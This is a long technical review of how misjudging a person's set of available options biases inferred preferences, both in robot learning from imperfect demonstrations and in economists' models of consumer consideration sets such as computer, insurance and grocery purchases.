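They define risk by comparing the learner's entropy with that of an ideal learner that knows the true choice set. A learner with less entropy than the ideal is risk-seeking, or overconfident, and one with more is risk-averse, or too cautious.

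According to Proposition 1, learners that overestimate the choice set are risk-seeking and learners that underestimate it are risk-averse. The chosen option has to beat every other option in the set, so adding options never increases the number of rewards consistent with the choice, and removing options never decreases it.

Having fewer possible rewards also implies lower entropy only if the prior is roughly even. If a learner gives one reward a prior probability of 98% and two others 1% each, ruling out the first leaves the other two at 50% each, and entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.69 nats. This cannot happen with a uniform prior.

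**Proposition 2** concerns the worst case for a learner that overestimates. Its set may include an option that is better than anything the person could do. The true reward then fails to rank her choice first, and the learner rules it out. If her choice is the best option under some other reward, the learner becomes certain of that one. (In the coffee example with five motions, the 75% motion is the best under neither reward, so a learner with hard constraints would rule out both and could notice that something was wrong.)

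Proposition 3 gives the worst case for a learner that underestimates her choice set. If the assumed set contains only the option she chose, every reward explains the choice equally well, so the posterior equals the prior and the learner learns nothing. It can't do worse than this under the assumptions, because the best of all her options is also the best of any smaller set that includes it. Her choice therefore never rules out the true reward.

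A learner with a cautious posterior does not necessarily act cautiously. A robot that still assigns equal probability to the user wanting a spill and not wanting one has to do something with the cup. Its uncertainty protects the user only if the robot responds to it, for example by asking her or moving slowly. Jonnavittula and Losey define risk by the spread of the posterior, not by the reward the robot loses.

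**Proposition 4** returns to a finite β and deals with a robot that waits for the person to reveal her choice set through her demonstrations. Scale the rewards of her n options so that the worst has 0 and the best has 1. The probability that she shows a given worst option at least once in N demonstrations is then at most

1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N.

Suppose she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5. She flips it with probability 1/149.4 each time, so after 50 demonstrations there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen a flip. The robot would need about 446 demonstrations for a 95% chance. It needs to know that she could have flipped the cup, because her choice not to is the evidence that she cares about the coffee. If the robot has seen only the tilt, it is in the worst case of Proposition 3.

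The 29% figure depends on β. With β at 1, ten demonstrations would reveal the flip with 96% probability. But the waiting robot has another problem when no two demonstrations are exactly alike, as on a real arm. Each motion then appears once in the assumed set and once in the data. The rewards that best explain such data make all the demonstrations equally good, so the robot would infer that she is indifferent between them.

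### Generating worse versions of a demonstration

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the missing alternatives. Their algorithm begins with an assumed choice set that contains only the demonstrations. It then adds versions of each demonstration that the person could probably have produced with less skill or effort. There are three kinds:

- **Noisier versions.** The algorithm adds a random deformation to the path, as if she had made small mistakes with the joystick.
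- **Sparser versions.** The algorithm looks for a sequence of joystick inputs U that keeps the resulting path g(U) close to the demonstration ξ while using little input. It minimises ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁², where ‖U‖₁ is the total size of the inputs and λ sets how much sparseness counts against similarity.
- **More constant versions.** The algorithm replaces the second term with λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², which penalises changes from one input to the next. The result is a path that she could have produced by holding the joystick nearly still.

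The learner then applies the Boltzmann model to the enlarged set. If the sloppier versions spill more coffee than she did, the learner infers that she was trying not to spill. It can therefore learn to keep the cup upright even if every demonstration spills.

The learner treats each generated version, like any unchosen option, as one she considered and rejected. This inference is sound if she would have rejected it, which requires the version to be worse than her demonstration. Random noise doesn't always make it worse. Suppose she spills 75% and two noisy versions spill 65% and 85%. One is better than her demonstration and the other is worse by the same amount, so their effects cancel and the learner's odds stay even. If the algorithm also adds a sparse version that empties the cup, the probability that she wants the cup upright rises to 0.66 when β is 5. Noise is more informative about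 features that it nearly always makes worse, such as the smoothness of a path.

The more constant versions could mislead the learner in the opposite way. Someone whose hand shakes would produce a jerky path, and holding her input steady would give a smoother one that she would have preferred. The learner would assume she had rejected the smooth path and infer that she likes jerky motion.

The assumed set may also include motions that she could not have produced. The deformations change the path directly rather than through the joystick, so nothing guarantees that she could make them. The sparser and more constant versions do come from joystick inputs, but the algorithm does not check whether she could give those inputs. Jonnavittula and Losey say their method errs towards underestimating, which describes its usual tendency, but Propositions 1 and 3 apply only when she could have produced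 every generated version.

### Four simulations and a robot arm

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with different values of β. Each of the four environments had a limit that kept the person from showing what she wanted:

| Environment | Task | What limited the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | She saw only a small area around the point |
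| Cartpole | Keep a pole balanced upright | She could change her input only every so often |
| Lander | Land a craft on the moon | She could change her input only every so often |
| Swarm | Drive three race cars through obstacles | She controlled one car while all three moved |

The learner chose from a short list of possible rewards written by hand for each environment. Jonnavittula and Losey compared their algorithm with three others. The first, an ideal learner, was given the true choice set. The second, a standard Bayesian learner, assumed that the person could give any demonstration. The third, adapted from the D-REX method, compared each demonstration only with noisy versions of it.

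The paper's algorithm recovered what the simulated people wanted, even though their demonstrations fell short of it. The standard learner was more confident than the ideal one, while the noise-only learner and the paper's algorithm were less confident than the ideal one. Proposition 1 predicts this pattern for a perfectly rational person, and the simulations also showed it for people who made mistakes.

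Ten Virginia Tech students took part in the user study, controlling a seven-joint Franka arm with a two-axis joystick. In one task, they had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get round the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the hand's position. In another task, they stacked a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. The last task was the coffee example, with controls that tilted the cup whenever the arm moved across the table.

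Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task, and three learners used them: the standard one, the noise-only one and the full algorithm. Jonnavittula and Losey measured the distance between the true and the inferred reward weights. They also measured regret, defined here as the true reward of the best possible trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot learned. (In the gridworld study, the baseline was a learner with the correct choice set.)

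The standard learner reproduced the participants' flawed demonstrations. The full algorithm had lower error and regret than the noise-only learner and produced nearly optimal trajectories. After watching what each robot had learned, participants rated the full algorithm higher than the other two on trust, on whether the robot had understood their aim and on whether they would use it again (p < 0.01).

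The results show that sloppier alternatives can help when the controls prevent people from demonstrating the best behaviour. The experimenters designed every task so that the controls did this, so the study did not test how much worse the algorithm does with people who can show exactly what they want. It also did not include people with physical disabilities, for whom the method is meant. Their limits may vary from person to person, whereas the joystick setting was the same for everybody. The method also has settings that need tuning, such as λ, and Jonnavittula and Losey note that the right values may depend on the environment.

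### Why small sets can make a learner cautious or overconfident

Proposition 1 implies that a learner with too small a choice set is too cautious, which seems to contradict the gridworld study, where such learners (class A1) were overconfident.

The effect of one added option on the odds suggests an explanation. Proposition 1 assumes that the person makes no mistakes, but with a finite β, people sometimes choose the second-best option. A reward that explains the choice well will also give a high probability to similar options. Adding a similar option that the person did not choose therefore counts against the rewards that the choice supports, and the posterior becomes more even. An option unlike the chosen one usually has the opposite effect, because it is attractive mainly under rewards that explain the choice badly.

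An example shows both effects. A person can carry a cup in three ways:

- Motion a spills 10% of the coffee and takes 10 seconds.
- Motion b spills nothing and takes 12 seconds.
- Motion c spills everything and takes 5 seconds.

The learner starts with three equally likely reward functions, in which she cares only about spilling, only about time, or about both. Losing the whole cup lowers the reward by 1 if she cares about spilling, and each second lowers it by 0.1 if she cares about time. She actually cares about both, and she picks her best option, a. The table gives the entropy of the learner's posterior in nats, which would be 1.10 if all three reward functions were still equally likely.

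| β | Assumed set has all three | Without b, the similar motion | Without c, the dissimilar motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| No mistakes | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Leaving out the dissimilar motion makes the learner too cautious at every β, while leaving out the similar one makes it overconfident when β is 2 or 5 and too cautious when β is 10 or more. At low β, the learner predicts that she will confuse a and b, so her choice between them is weak evidence of what she wants. At high β, it predicts that she will notice the difference, so her choice of a over b almost rules out the reward on which only spilling matters. A learner that leaves out b misses this evidence.

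This explanation fits both results. The generated sets in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations kept close variants of the demonstration, and the motions they left out were mostly unlike it, which should make a learner cautious even when people make mistakes. The gridworld learners also allowed for mistakes, but their sets left out paths at random, so they may have lacked many that resembled the chosen one. Neither paper tested the explanation. A simple test would be to repeat Freedman and colleagues' A1 runs at several values of β, because the overconfidence should disappear as β grows.

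### Which error costs more reward

Confidence matters less to the user than what the robot then does. Assume again that the person picks the best option she has and that the assumed set includes it. If the assumed set is a proper subset of hers, her choice is the best option in both sets, so the error is always A1. If the assumed set is too large, the error is A2 if the best option in it was available to her, and B2 if it was not.

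The advice on choice sets conflicts because people differ in what they are able to demonstrate. A designer who uses a large set assumes that the person could have done the best thing in it. That is reasonable for someone drawing a route on a map with plenty of time, but not for someone moving a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. Using a small set loses some evidence in the first case but avoids inferring the opposite of what the person wants in the second.

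If we take the gridworld averages at face value (a regret of 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2 and 0.23 for B2), the small set is better when the chance that she could not do the best thing is above about 30%. But none of these averages differs significantly from zero, so the threshold could be almost anywhere. It would also be different for a task in which a reversed reward is more dangerous.

Freedman and colleagues also prefer large sets because they make B3 errors less likely. A B3 error requires the assumed set to contain something that the person could not do, so a true subset of her options cannot cause one. But a generated set causes one if a noisy deformation keeps the cup more level than she could manage and the set omits some of the worse motions that she avoided. A designer who wants the protection of a small set therefore has to make sure that the person could have done everything in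 it.

The person's mistakes weaken the argument for both sides. If she mistakenly shows her second-best option, a small assumed set may not contain the best one. The true reward can then lose probability even though the assumed set is a subset of the options she actually had.

### Inferring what a person is able to do

A learner that could find out what the person is able to do would not have to choose between the two errors. But it would have to infer both the person's abilities and what they want from the same demonstration. If a cup arrives three quarters empty, the person may have wanted it full and been unable to manage it, or may be skilled and have wanted it that way. Recent methods mostly hold one of the two fixed. Jonnavittula and Losey guess the choice set and infer the reward, while others start from a known reward and infer the abilities.

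Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a robot that shares household chores with a new partner. If the partner leaves a bulky object for the robot, she may have a plan or be unable to lift it. Their method represents a partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent. It draws many lists at random, plans how the team would do the task under each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened.

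They compared it with an optimistic robot, which assumed that the partner could do everything, and a pessimistic one, which assumed she had an ability only after seeing her use it. The optimistic robot corresponds to a large assumed set, and the pessimistic one to the waiting robot of Proposition 4. In a simulated apartment with 20 abilities, the method made almost no errors after five tasks. The optimistic robot never corrected its assumption, and the pessimistic one improved more slowly than the method did.

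People were harder to predict. Fifteen participants played 225 recorded games of a cooking game in which the experimenters had disabled some of their commands. The original method rarely matched what they did, because it compared each game with a single plan. A version that considered up to 50 different plans per list did better, with errors of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27 for the three kinds of restriction, compared with 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46. If these errors are shares of the ten abilities, as the values suggest, the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a robot that assumed no restriction would have had an error of 0.30 on the two restrictions that removed three abilities each. Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that abilities alone do not predict behaviour when several strategies work equally well, and they leave inferring abilities and preferences together to future work.

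A teammate's actions are a second source of evidence. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates two robots carrying an object together, where one has hidden limits on its joints or its direction of movement. A third robot observes them, is given the goal, and scores each possible limit with a model of noisily rational choice. The other robot in the pair has to compensate for its limited partner, so its movements are informative too. With two arms on fixed bases and eight demonstrations, the error was 0.019 when the observer used both robots' actions and 0.043 when it used only the limited robot's.

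The observer then took the healthy robot's place in new tasks with obstacles. The fixed-base pair succeeded in 85.2% of trials, close to the 88.9% it reached with the true limits. A planner that ignored the limits never succeeded. These conditions were favourable because the same model of choice both produced and interpreted the demonstrations, and the true limit was always on the observer's list. Ye and colleagues mention teams of humans and robots as a future extension.

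Another approach avoids the choice set. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, train a robot on demonstrations from people whose controls allow only some of its actions. The learner ignores which actions they took and estimates how close each state is to the end of the task. It then rewards the robot for progress by any route. In one test, people demonstrated on a real robot arm, using a joystick that moved it one axis at a time. A robot that imitated the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, and one trained on progress took 12. The method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal, even if slowly or clumsily. It would probably not help the coffee user, because her demonstrations end with a mostly empty cup, which the learner would take for the goal.

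In Losey's later work, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), the learner copies behaviour directly instead of inferring a reward. It treats every action within a distance Δ of the demonstrated one as something the person may have meant, and looks for a simple rule that passes close to all her examples. The earlier algorithm instead counts those nearby actions as options she rejected. Which assumption is right depends on the kind of error she makes. The newer method is suited to averaging out random slips, and Sagheb and Losey found that it learned better policies than existing methods from 20 human demonstrators. But if she tilts a cup the same way every time, the tilt already follows a simple rule, so the learner would have little reason to correct it.

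Some methods treat the demonstrations as weaker evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, so a robot can still learn about speed from a person who controls tilt badly, while learning little about tilt. The robot then explains what is unclear and asks the person for corrective demonstrations, which the coffee user could not give. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows each of several imperfect demonstrators to fall short of the best behaviour by a bounded amount, and keeps every reward that is consistent with all their demonstrations. The bound has to be large enough to cover a 75% spill, or the learner will rule out the true reward as before.

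Abilities carry over between tasks more reliably than preferences do, so a robot could ask the user to do a few tasks with known goals, such as moving an empty cup to a marked spot without tilting it. If she tilts that cup too, the robot has evidence about her control of the arm that does not depend on what she wants done with the coffee.

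## Shoppers who do not notice every product

Unlike the coffee user, who knew of a better motion but could not make it, a shopper could buy any product on the shelf. But she will only buy one that she notices, and sales records do not show what she noticed. The products a buyer considers are her choice set, which economists also call her consideration set. Economists have estimated how much analysts misread preferences when they assume that every buyer considered everything on sale.

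### Averaging over possible choice sets

In 1977, the economist Charles Manski gave a formula for choices from sets that the analyst cannot see. If a person considers the set C with probability π(C), she chooses c with probability

P(c | θ) = Σ π(C) P(c | θ, C), where the sum runs over every set C that contains c.

Each term multiplies the chance that she considers the set C by the chance that she then picks c from it. Assuming that everyone considers every product means setting π to 1 for the full list and to 0 for every other set.

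Suppose a shop sells A and B. People who see both choose A 80% of the time, but half of the buyers see only B. A's share of sales is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. With β = 1, an analyst who assumes everyone saw both products infers that A's reward minus B's is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. The true difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or +1.39.

An analyst who knows that half of the buyers overlook A can use Manski's formula to get the right difference. But the analyst cannot tell from the 40% share how many overlook it, and needs other evidence about attention. The share would be the same if everyone saw both products and 40% chose A, or if two thirds saw both and 60% of them chose A. The formula also has many terms, since 17 products can form 131,071 choice sets.

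### Advertising and computer prices

*Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry* (Goeree, 2008) used advertising as this other evidence. It combined sales of 723 computer models to American homes between 1996 and 1998 with the manufacturers' advertising spending and a survey of households' media habits and purchases. In the model, a household's chance of knowing about a computer depends on the advertising, the household's exposure to it and how long the computer has been on sale. The household then chooses among the computers it knows about.

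Estimated sensitivity to price was much lower when Goeree allowed for households not knowing every computer. Under the assumption that they knew them all, a 1% price increase would reduce sales of one Compaq Presario model by about 29%, compared with 3.5% in Goeree's model. For an IBM ThinkPad, the two figures were 40% and 5%. Firms can charge little more than their costs when customers leave so easily, so the median markup was 5% of the price in the full-knowledge model, compared with 15% in Goeree's.

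She explains the difference with three firms that sell identical products to three groups of people. Each group knows only its own firm's product, so each firm is in effect a monopolist. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows all three products would treat them as close substitutes and expect a price increase to drive customers away.

Goeree inferred the markups from her demand estimates rather than observing them, so the comparison does not prove that 15% is correct. It also relies on the assumption that advertising tells people about a computer without making them like it more. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, doubt such assumptions and propose a method in which any feature may affect both attention and preference.

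### What price changes reveal about attention

Their method compares how product B's price affects product A's share with how A's price affects B's share. In the Boltzmann model, if a dollar matters equally whichever product the buyer spends it on, a small increase in B's price adds as much to A's share as the same increase in A's price adds to B's. The two effects can differ if prices also influence which products people notice.

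In the simplest version, each buyer has a default, such as last year's insurance plan. She considers every product with probability μ, and otherwise keeps the default without looking at anything else. A higher default price p₀ makes her more likely to look around. If s₀ is the share of the default, and sⱼ and pⱼ are the share and price of a rival, then

(effect of p₀ on sⱼ − effect of pⱼ on s₀) / sⱼ = proportional change in μ per dollar of p₀.

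The analyst can estimate everything on the left from sales and prices. Suppose B is the default in the shop, μ is 50%, each dollar of price lowers a product's reward by 0.1, and each dollar added to B's price prompts another 2% of buyers to look around. Raising B's price by a dollar then adds about 2.4 percentage points to A's share, with 0.8 points from buyers who were already comparing the two products and 1.6 from those who start to. Raising A's price by a dollar adds only 0.8 points to B's share. The difference of 1.6 points, divided by A's share of 40%, is 0.04, which matches the 4% proportional rise in attention from 50% to 52%.

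This calculation gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would look around if the default became expensive enough, or that μ follows a particular curve. With the second assumption, two default prices are enough.

The method cannot detect inattention that does not depend on price. If half of the buyers overlook A whatever the products cost, the two price effects are equal. An analyst who assumes that a very high price would make every buyer attentive then wrongly concludes that every buyer was already attentive, and arrives at −0.41 again. Unequal effects are therefore evidence that people overlook products, but people may also overlook products when the effects are equal.

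Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also require that the hidden reasons for noticing a product be unrelated to the hidden reasons for liking it, and they restrict how rivals' features can affect attention. In a second version of the model, for example, the chance that a buyer notices a product depends only on that product's features.

### A test with known choice sets

To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ran an experiment in which they knew the choice sets. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to choose 50 times among items from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten products at random prices, and the students had to look at it for at least ten seconds. Expensive products appeared more often, and five of the ten appeared less often than the others at any given price. At the end, each student received the item from one randomly selected choice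 and the rest of the $25 in cash.

The table compares four estimates made from the same choices. The last column shows the reward of one of the rarer products minus the reward of the tenth product, at equal prices.

| What the analyst assumes or knows | Effect of one dollar on reward | Rare product minus tenth product |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw all ten products | −0.054 | −1.41 |
| The products on each screen | −0.173 | +0.37 |
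| Attention inferred by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | +1.47 |
| Attention inferred by matching price responses | −0.157 | +0.61 |

Assuming that the students saw all ten products made them seem less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. Expensive products sold well partly because they were on the screen more often, but under this assumption their sales suggested that students did not mind paying. The assumption also made the rare product seem disliked because it was rarely on the screen. Dividing the last column by the price effect converts it to dollars, and by that measure the rare product appears to be worth $26 less than the tenth, when it is worth about $2 more.

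Both estimates based on inferred attention came close to the correct price effect. They were less precise for the rare product, with standard errors of 0.54 and 0.41, because the students had few opportunities to choose it. The test favoured the model because Abaluck and Adams-Prassl generated the screens with the same attention formula that their model assumes, so only the students' preferences could depart from it.

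The bias in price sensitivity was in the opposite direction from the one Goeree found. Assuming that buyers consider the full list of products makes them look indifferent to price if expensive products are easier to notice, and too sensitive to price if buyers stay with a product because they know of no alternative. An analyst therefore cannot correct for inattention by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

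### Insurance and the dislike of risk

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. Their data covered 79,286 people choosing among about 12 plans each in 2008 and 2009, and 93.7% of them kept the plan they had. If everyone had considered every plan, only a strong dislike of switching could explain this, and a model with that assumption estimated the cost of getting used to a new plan at $1,224. A model that allowed for inattention lowered the estimate to $287. The second model also estimated that only 15% of people looked beyond their current plan and that the average person considered about two plans.

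People appeared to like plans with unpredictable costs in the full-list model, but to dislike them in the model that allowed for inattention.

The two models predict different results from a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If switching is as costly as the first model implies, people would opt out. Under the second model, moving everyone would help little on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would help a lot. Nobody observed which plans these people considered, but their responses to prices suggest inattention. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of their own plan as to the premiums of rival plans.

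*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) studied how households choose a car insurance deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. Some households chose a $200 deductible, which is not the best option at any level of risk aversion. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs as much extra premium as lowering it from $200 to $100 but buys half as much additional cover, so a household that finds the first step worthwhile should take the second too. The Boltzmann model would treat the choice of $200 as a slip, but Barseghyan and colleagues explain it by supposing that these households did not consider all the deductibles.

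They found that assuming households consider nearly every option makes them look significantly less averse to risk than they are. They estimate that a $250 deductible would most often be the best choice, but that few households consider it. A household that overlooks it and takes a higher deductible appears willing to bear more risk than it wants to.

The bias can also differ between groups in the same data. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) divides households into two groups. Households in the first group dislike risk because losing money hurts more the less they have, while those in the second give too much weight to the chance of a loss. Assuming that households considered every option raised the estimated risk aversion of the first group by more than 40% and lowered that of the second by about a third.

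### Using only products the buyer must have known

All these studies model attention in order to average over it. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) describes an alternative in which the analyst compares the chosen product only with others the buyer certainly considered.

Suppose buyers see A, B and a third product, X, with exponentiated rewards of 4, 1 and 5. Their shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. An analyst who leaves out X and everyone who bought it finds four buyers of A for every buyer of B, and correctly infers that A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. A also had a 40% share in the shop where half of the buyers overlooked it, but the analyst there included A in the choice sets of buyers who had not seen it, and inferred a difference of −0.41. As with the drivers' routes, IIA lets the analyst estimate rewards from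 a suitable subset of the true choice set, but adding products that people never considered generally causes a lasting bias.

The data must exclude the buyers of omitted products. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* shows that surveys offering hypothetical products and a "none" option can mislead analysts, because some respondents answer "none" when they have in mind a real product that is missing from the survey. If the hypothetical product and buying nothing each have an exponentiated reward of 1, and the real product has 2, then 75% answer "none". The analyst infers that the hypothetical product's reward is 1.10 lower than the reward of buying nothing, although the two are equal.

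Crawford and colleagues use past purchases to build a usable subset, which they call a sufficient set. If a shopper's choice set stays the same over time, it must contain everything she ever buys. If it only grows as she discovers products, it contains everything she has bought before. If several people face the same choice environment, each person's set contains whatever any of them bought. The analyst must also assume that unobserved tastes do not determine who gets which choice set.

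These conditions turned out to be too weak. *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (2022) added a symmetry requirement, under which any series of purchases in the sufficient set would have led the analyst to build the same set.

An extreme case shows why this is necessary. Suppose shoppers buy product 1 with probability 0.8 and product 2 otherwise, and the analyst sees two purchases by each shopper. A shopper who buys the same product twice has a set of one product and provides no information. Everyone else has bought each product once, so the analyst infers that the two are equally attractive, when the true difference in utility is 1.39. The error arises because the set depends on the choices, which violates the condition behind McFadden's sampling correction. Under the corrected rule, the analyst compares the order in which a shopper bought the two products only with the reverse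 order. This comparison cannot show which product she likes more in general, but it shows how sensitive she is to price if the prices changed between purchases.

Crawford and colleagues recalculated their estimates from chocolate bar purchases for the correction, and the results depended heavily on the choice set. The average price coefficient was −1.74 with a complete list of products, −0.78 with the products each person had bought before and −0.60 with those bought in the previous year. The estimated value to a buyer of a typical increase in advertising also fell, from 53 pence with the complete list, almost the price of a bar, to 26 pence with the previous year's purchases.

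Sufficient sets can also be used to test the complete list. If two lists both lie within people's true choice sets, their estimates should differ only by chance. The price coefficients estimated from the complete list and from past purchases differed significantly at the 1% level for 66% of the sample. Those estimated from the last 12 and the last 11 months of purchases differed significantly for only 16%.

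### Overlooked products and near-duplicates

Near-duplicates break this method because they violate IIA. On Debreu's view of the two buses, half of travellers take the car and a quarter take each bus. An analyst who leaves out the red bus and its passengers finds two car drivers for every blue bus passenger and infers a utility difference of ln 2, or 0.69. But travellers who have only the car and the blue bus choose each equally often. The red bus has already taken half of the blue bus's passengers, and leaving it out of the analysis does not correct for that.

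Near-duplicates also make the test ambiguous. Economists test IIA itself by comparing estimates from a full list and a shorter one, so if the estimates for chocolate differ, buyers may have overlooked some bars or some bars may be close substitutes. Crawford and colleagues note that estimating from subsets can also work in several models without IIA, but the analyst must then correctly model which products are similar.

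Market shares cannot distinguish the two problems either. Suppose the car and both buses are equally attractive and no traveller treats the buses as duplicates. Each traveller always notices the car but notices each bus with a probability of 63%, independently of the other. Manski's formula then gives the car 50% and each bus 25%, the same shares that Debreu expected from people who notice every option but treat the buses as duplicates. Withdrawing the red bus would distinguish the explanations, because the car's share would stay at 50% if travellers treat the buses as duplicates and rise to 68% if they sometimes overlook them.

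The method based on price responses is less vulnerable. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl point out that a nested logit, which groups similar products, also predicts that two products' prices affect each other's shares equally. Similarity alone would therefore not produce the unequal effects that they attribute to inattention. However, their estimates use the Boltzmann model within each choice set, so near-duplicates could still bias the preferences they infer.

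### Choice sets that depend on taste

An analyst can know every choice set exactly and still misread preferences. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog 75% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do the opposite. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Most cat people see only a cat and a dog, while most dog people also see a fish:

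| | Share who see a fish | Share who choose a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people | 25% | 25% |
| Dog people | 75% | 75% |

Of the people who see no fish, 50% choose a dog, compared with 70% of those who see one. This is because someone who sees a fish is probably a dog person, not because the fish makes dogs more attractive. If everyone saw the same pets, 62.5% would choose a dog, whether or not the pets included a fish. Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice-set confounding. It causes no problem if the choice sets are unrelated to who is choosing, or if everyone has the same preferences. Otherwise, people who each follow the Boltzmann model can together produce any pattern of choices.

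An apparent violation of IIA is therefore weak evidence that people group similar options. Researchers often test models without IIA on two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. The compilers inferred each person's options from their circumstances, for example by including walking only for trips under four miles. For trips to work, letting the other available options affect an option's appeal improved the log-likelihood by 85, which is highly significant. Once the model included the travellers' characteristics, the improvement fell to 20 and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). The shopping trips showed the same pattern.

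Online shops create this problem when they recommend products that suit the customer. Tomlinson and colleagues corrected for it in data on Expedia hotel searches by weighting each booking by the inverse of the probability that a customer with those search details would see that list of hotels. This greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices in all four models they tried, probably because a customer whose search results all match her tastes can take the cheapest, whereas among random hotels she would pay more for a good location or more stars.

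The correction requires that the search details include everything about the customer that influenced the list, and that every customer had some chance of seeing every list. The first condition is plausible when an algorithm builds the list from data that the analyst also has. It is much less plausible when people find products by browsing, because the analyst can learn little from age or party size about why someone clicked on a page. The analyst can instead include the customer's characteristics in the reward, but those characteristics must then capture all relevant differences in taste.

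Accurate predictions can hide this problem. When Tomlinson and colleagues made simulated choice sets depend more on taste, uncorrected models got better at predicting new choices from sets assigned in the same way but worse at predicting choices from random sets. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2023) report in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* that models with a consideration stage predict choices on online platforms much better than standard models. As with the models of drivers, this accuracy is weaker evidence about the preferences the models infer.

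An analyst can narrow down preferences without assuming how tastes and choice sets are related. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows any relation between them and gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. In the shop with two products, suppose the analyst knows only that everyone saw B and that no more than half of the buyers overlooked A. The 40% who bought A must have preferred it at the time. Anywhere from none to all of those who overlooked A might also have preferred it, so the share of buyers who prefer A is between 40% and 90%.

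## Whether a small error in the choice model stays small in the reward

A learner will never know exactly which options a person considered or which ones she treats as alike. Improving its estimates of these is worth the effort only if a nearly correct choice model leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the reward, but that under certain conditions the error in the reward stays small.

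They measure the reward error as the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², where θ* are the true parameters and θ̃ are the parameters that make the observed choices most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Bobu and colleagues used to compare posteriors. Here it is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of each choice's real probability divided by its probability under the assumed model.

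### A tiny model error with a large reward error

The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as the motions of a robot arm. For any assumed model, dataset and tolerance, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than the tolerance but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They choose a θ* far from the θ̃ that the learner infers. For a person with θ*, they make the probability density very high in a narrow interval around each observed action. The intervals hold so little probability that the divergence from the assumed model stays below the tolerance. But the observed actions are now the most likely ones for a person with θ*, so a learner with the correct model would infer θ*.

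According to the theorem, the squared reward error exceeds half the square of the greatest distance between two candidate rewards. The construction guarantees only about a quarter of that square, which is still a very large error. A θ̃ in the middle of the range is never more than half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the square.

In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. A person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if her θ is below 0.001, the probability density of her choices in a tiny interval around 1 is a billion times higher than the model predicts. A learner that sees her choose 1 infers a θ near 1 when her θ is actually near 0.

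For the divergence to be 0.02, the interval must be so narrow that she picks from it only about once in a thousand choices. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and accept that its data may not represent what the person usually does. A learner with many observations would be almost unaffected, but a robot that learns from one demonstration could happen to see one of these rare choices and be misled.

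### A bound on the reward error

The positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of every choice, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c, for some c above zero. Hong and colleagues then show that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the average is over datasets and the divergence is the one at θ*. They also assume that a learner with the correct model would recover θ* from the same data, so the bound leaves out the error that comes from having few observations.

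If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Boltzmann model for whole trajectories is always log-concave. With one feature, the curvature is β² times the variance of that feature across the options, weighted by their probabilities under the model. The constant c is the smallest such curvature over the candidate rewards. It is close to zero if the options barely differ in the feature, or if some candidate reward makes one option almost certain.

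Models of single actions can violate the condition. In a 3-by-3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, so its probability falls and then rises as θ grows.

For large datasets, a short argument that is not in the paper gives a slightly stronger bound. Write K(θ) for the divergence when the model uses θ. The learner's fit minimises K, and strong log-concavity makes K rise by at least (c/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² as θ moves away from θ̃. At θ* this gives

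‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × [K(θ*) − K(θ̃)].

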